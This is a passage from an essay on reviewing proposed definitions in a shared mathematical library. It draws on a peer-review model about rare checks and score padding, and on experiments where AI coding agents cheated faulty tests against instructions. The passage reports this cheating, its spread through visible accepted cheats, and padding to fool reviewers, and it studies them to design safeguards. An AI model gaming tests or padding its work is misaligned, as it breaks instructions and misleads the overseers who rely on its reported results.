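Delayed review means admitting a definition provisionally, as Gangloff advises, and deciding whether to keep it once it has a record of use. The reviewer should count only uses by others, since the proposer can inflate the record by using the definition itself. By then, other work may depend on the definition, which makes it hard to remove.

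The date of the review also matters. If 40 of the 100 useful definitions only become useful after more than ten years, a review after two years will probably reject most of those 40. Keeping every definition has a drawback too, because each extra one adds an option to a prover's search. A sensible compromise is to move unused definitions out of the main library into an archive and try them again whenever a new set of problems becomes available. This would hardly have been practical for people in Peano's day, but a program can retry an old definition with fairly little computation.

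Reviewers may not be able to examine every definition, even late. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model this problem for scientific papers. Reviewers verify a share q of the submissions and judge the rest by a proxy. If r is the variance of the proxy's errors divided by the variance of true value, they derive

correlation between score and value = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × r).

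With r = 1 and half the submissions verified, the formula gives a correlation of 0.89. But the formula applies to a score that blends the two kinds of evidence for every submission. If reviewers fully verify some submissions and not others, as the model is described, (1 − q)² should be replaced by 1 − q, and the correlation is 0.82. For someone who can check 50 definitions in 10,000, both versions give 0.71, the same as with no checks. Rare checks do very little to improve the ranking of the definitions that nobody checked.

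Checks can also change what authors do. In a second part of the model, authors divide their effort between doing good work and improving its appearance. You and colleagues show that if checks are rare enough and appearances easy enough to improve, an author who cares only about the score puts no effort into the work. The scores can still look reliable when this happens. In their model, a failed check only removes the benefit of a good appearance. A developer could add a penalty. If it were 1,000 times the gain from padding, even a check rate of one in 200 would deter padding. But a severe penalty also creates an incentive for the system to learn padding that reviewers don't recognise.

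### When agents review one another

Teams of AI agents could propose definitions, build on them and review them in one shared library. Vaid (2026) studied a similar arrangement for programming in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, running 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the test, or cheat, against instructions, by writing code that passed it.

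When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that were also told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents who could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may look like permission, which fits the finding that agents copied the same cheat more often when the record marked it as accepted. Vaid also suggests that agents can learn a working method from any cheat they see, which would explain why many copied it even after it was rejected.

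Cheating could carry over from one problem to the next. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when those networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

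Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied a cheat marked as accepted in the record.

In a library of definitions, a usage count that trivial theorems can raise is the equivalent of the faulty test. If one agent pads its definition this way and the library accepts it, the other agents can see how it was padded and that it was accepted. Vaid's results suggest starting a fresh agent for each proposal, keeping the acceptance rule out of the instructions, and hiding from proposers both rejected entries and accepted ones that later turned out to be padded. However, *Flood and Harvest* implies that a generator can learn from examples of worthless mathematics, which hiding these entries would prevent. One way around this is to show rejected definitions to the judges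 but not to the proposers.

The experiments covered only programming, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Reviewers of definitions would have a harder job than the reviewer who caught 171 of 172 cheats, because code written to pass a faulty test breaks an explicit rule, while a trivial theorem about a new definition may be padding or a lemma that somebody needs.
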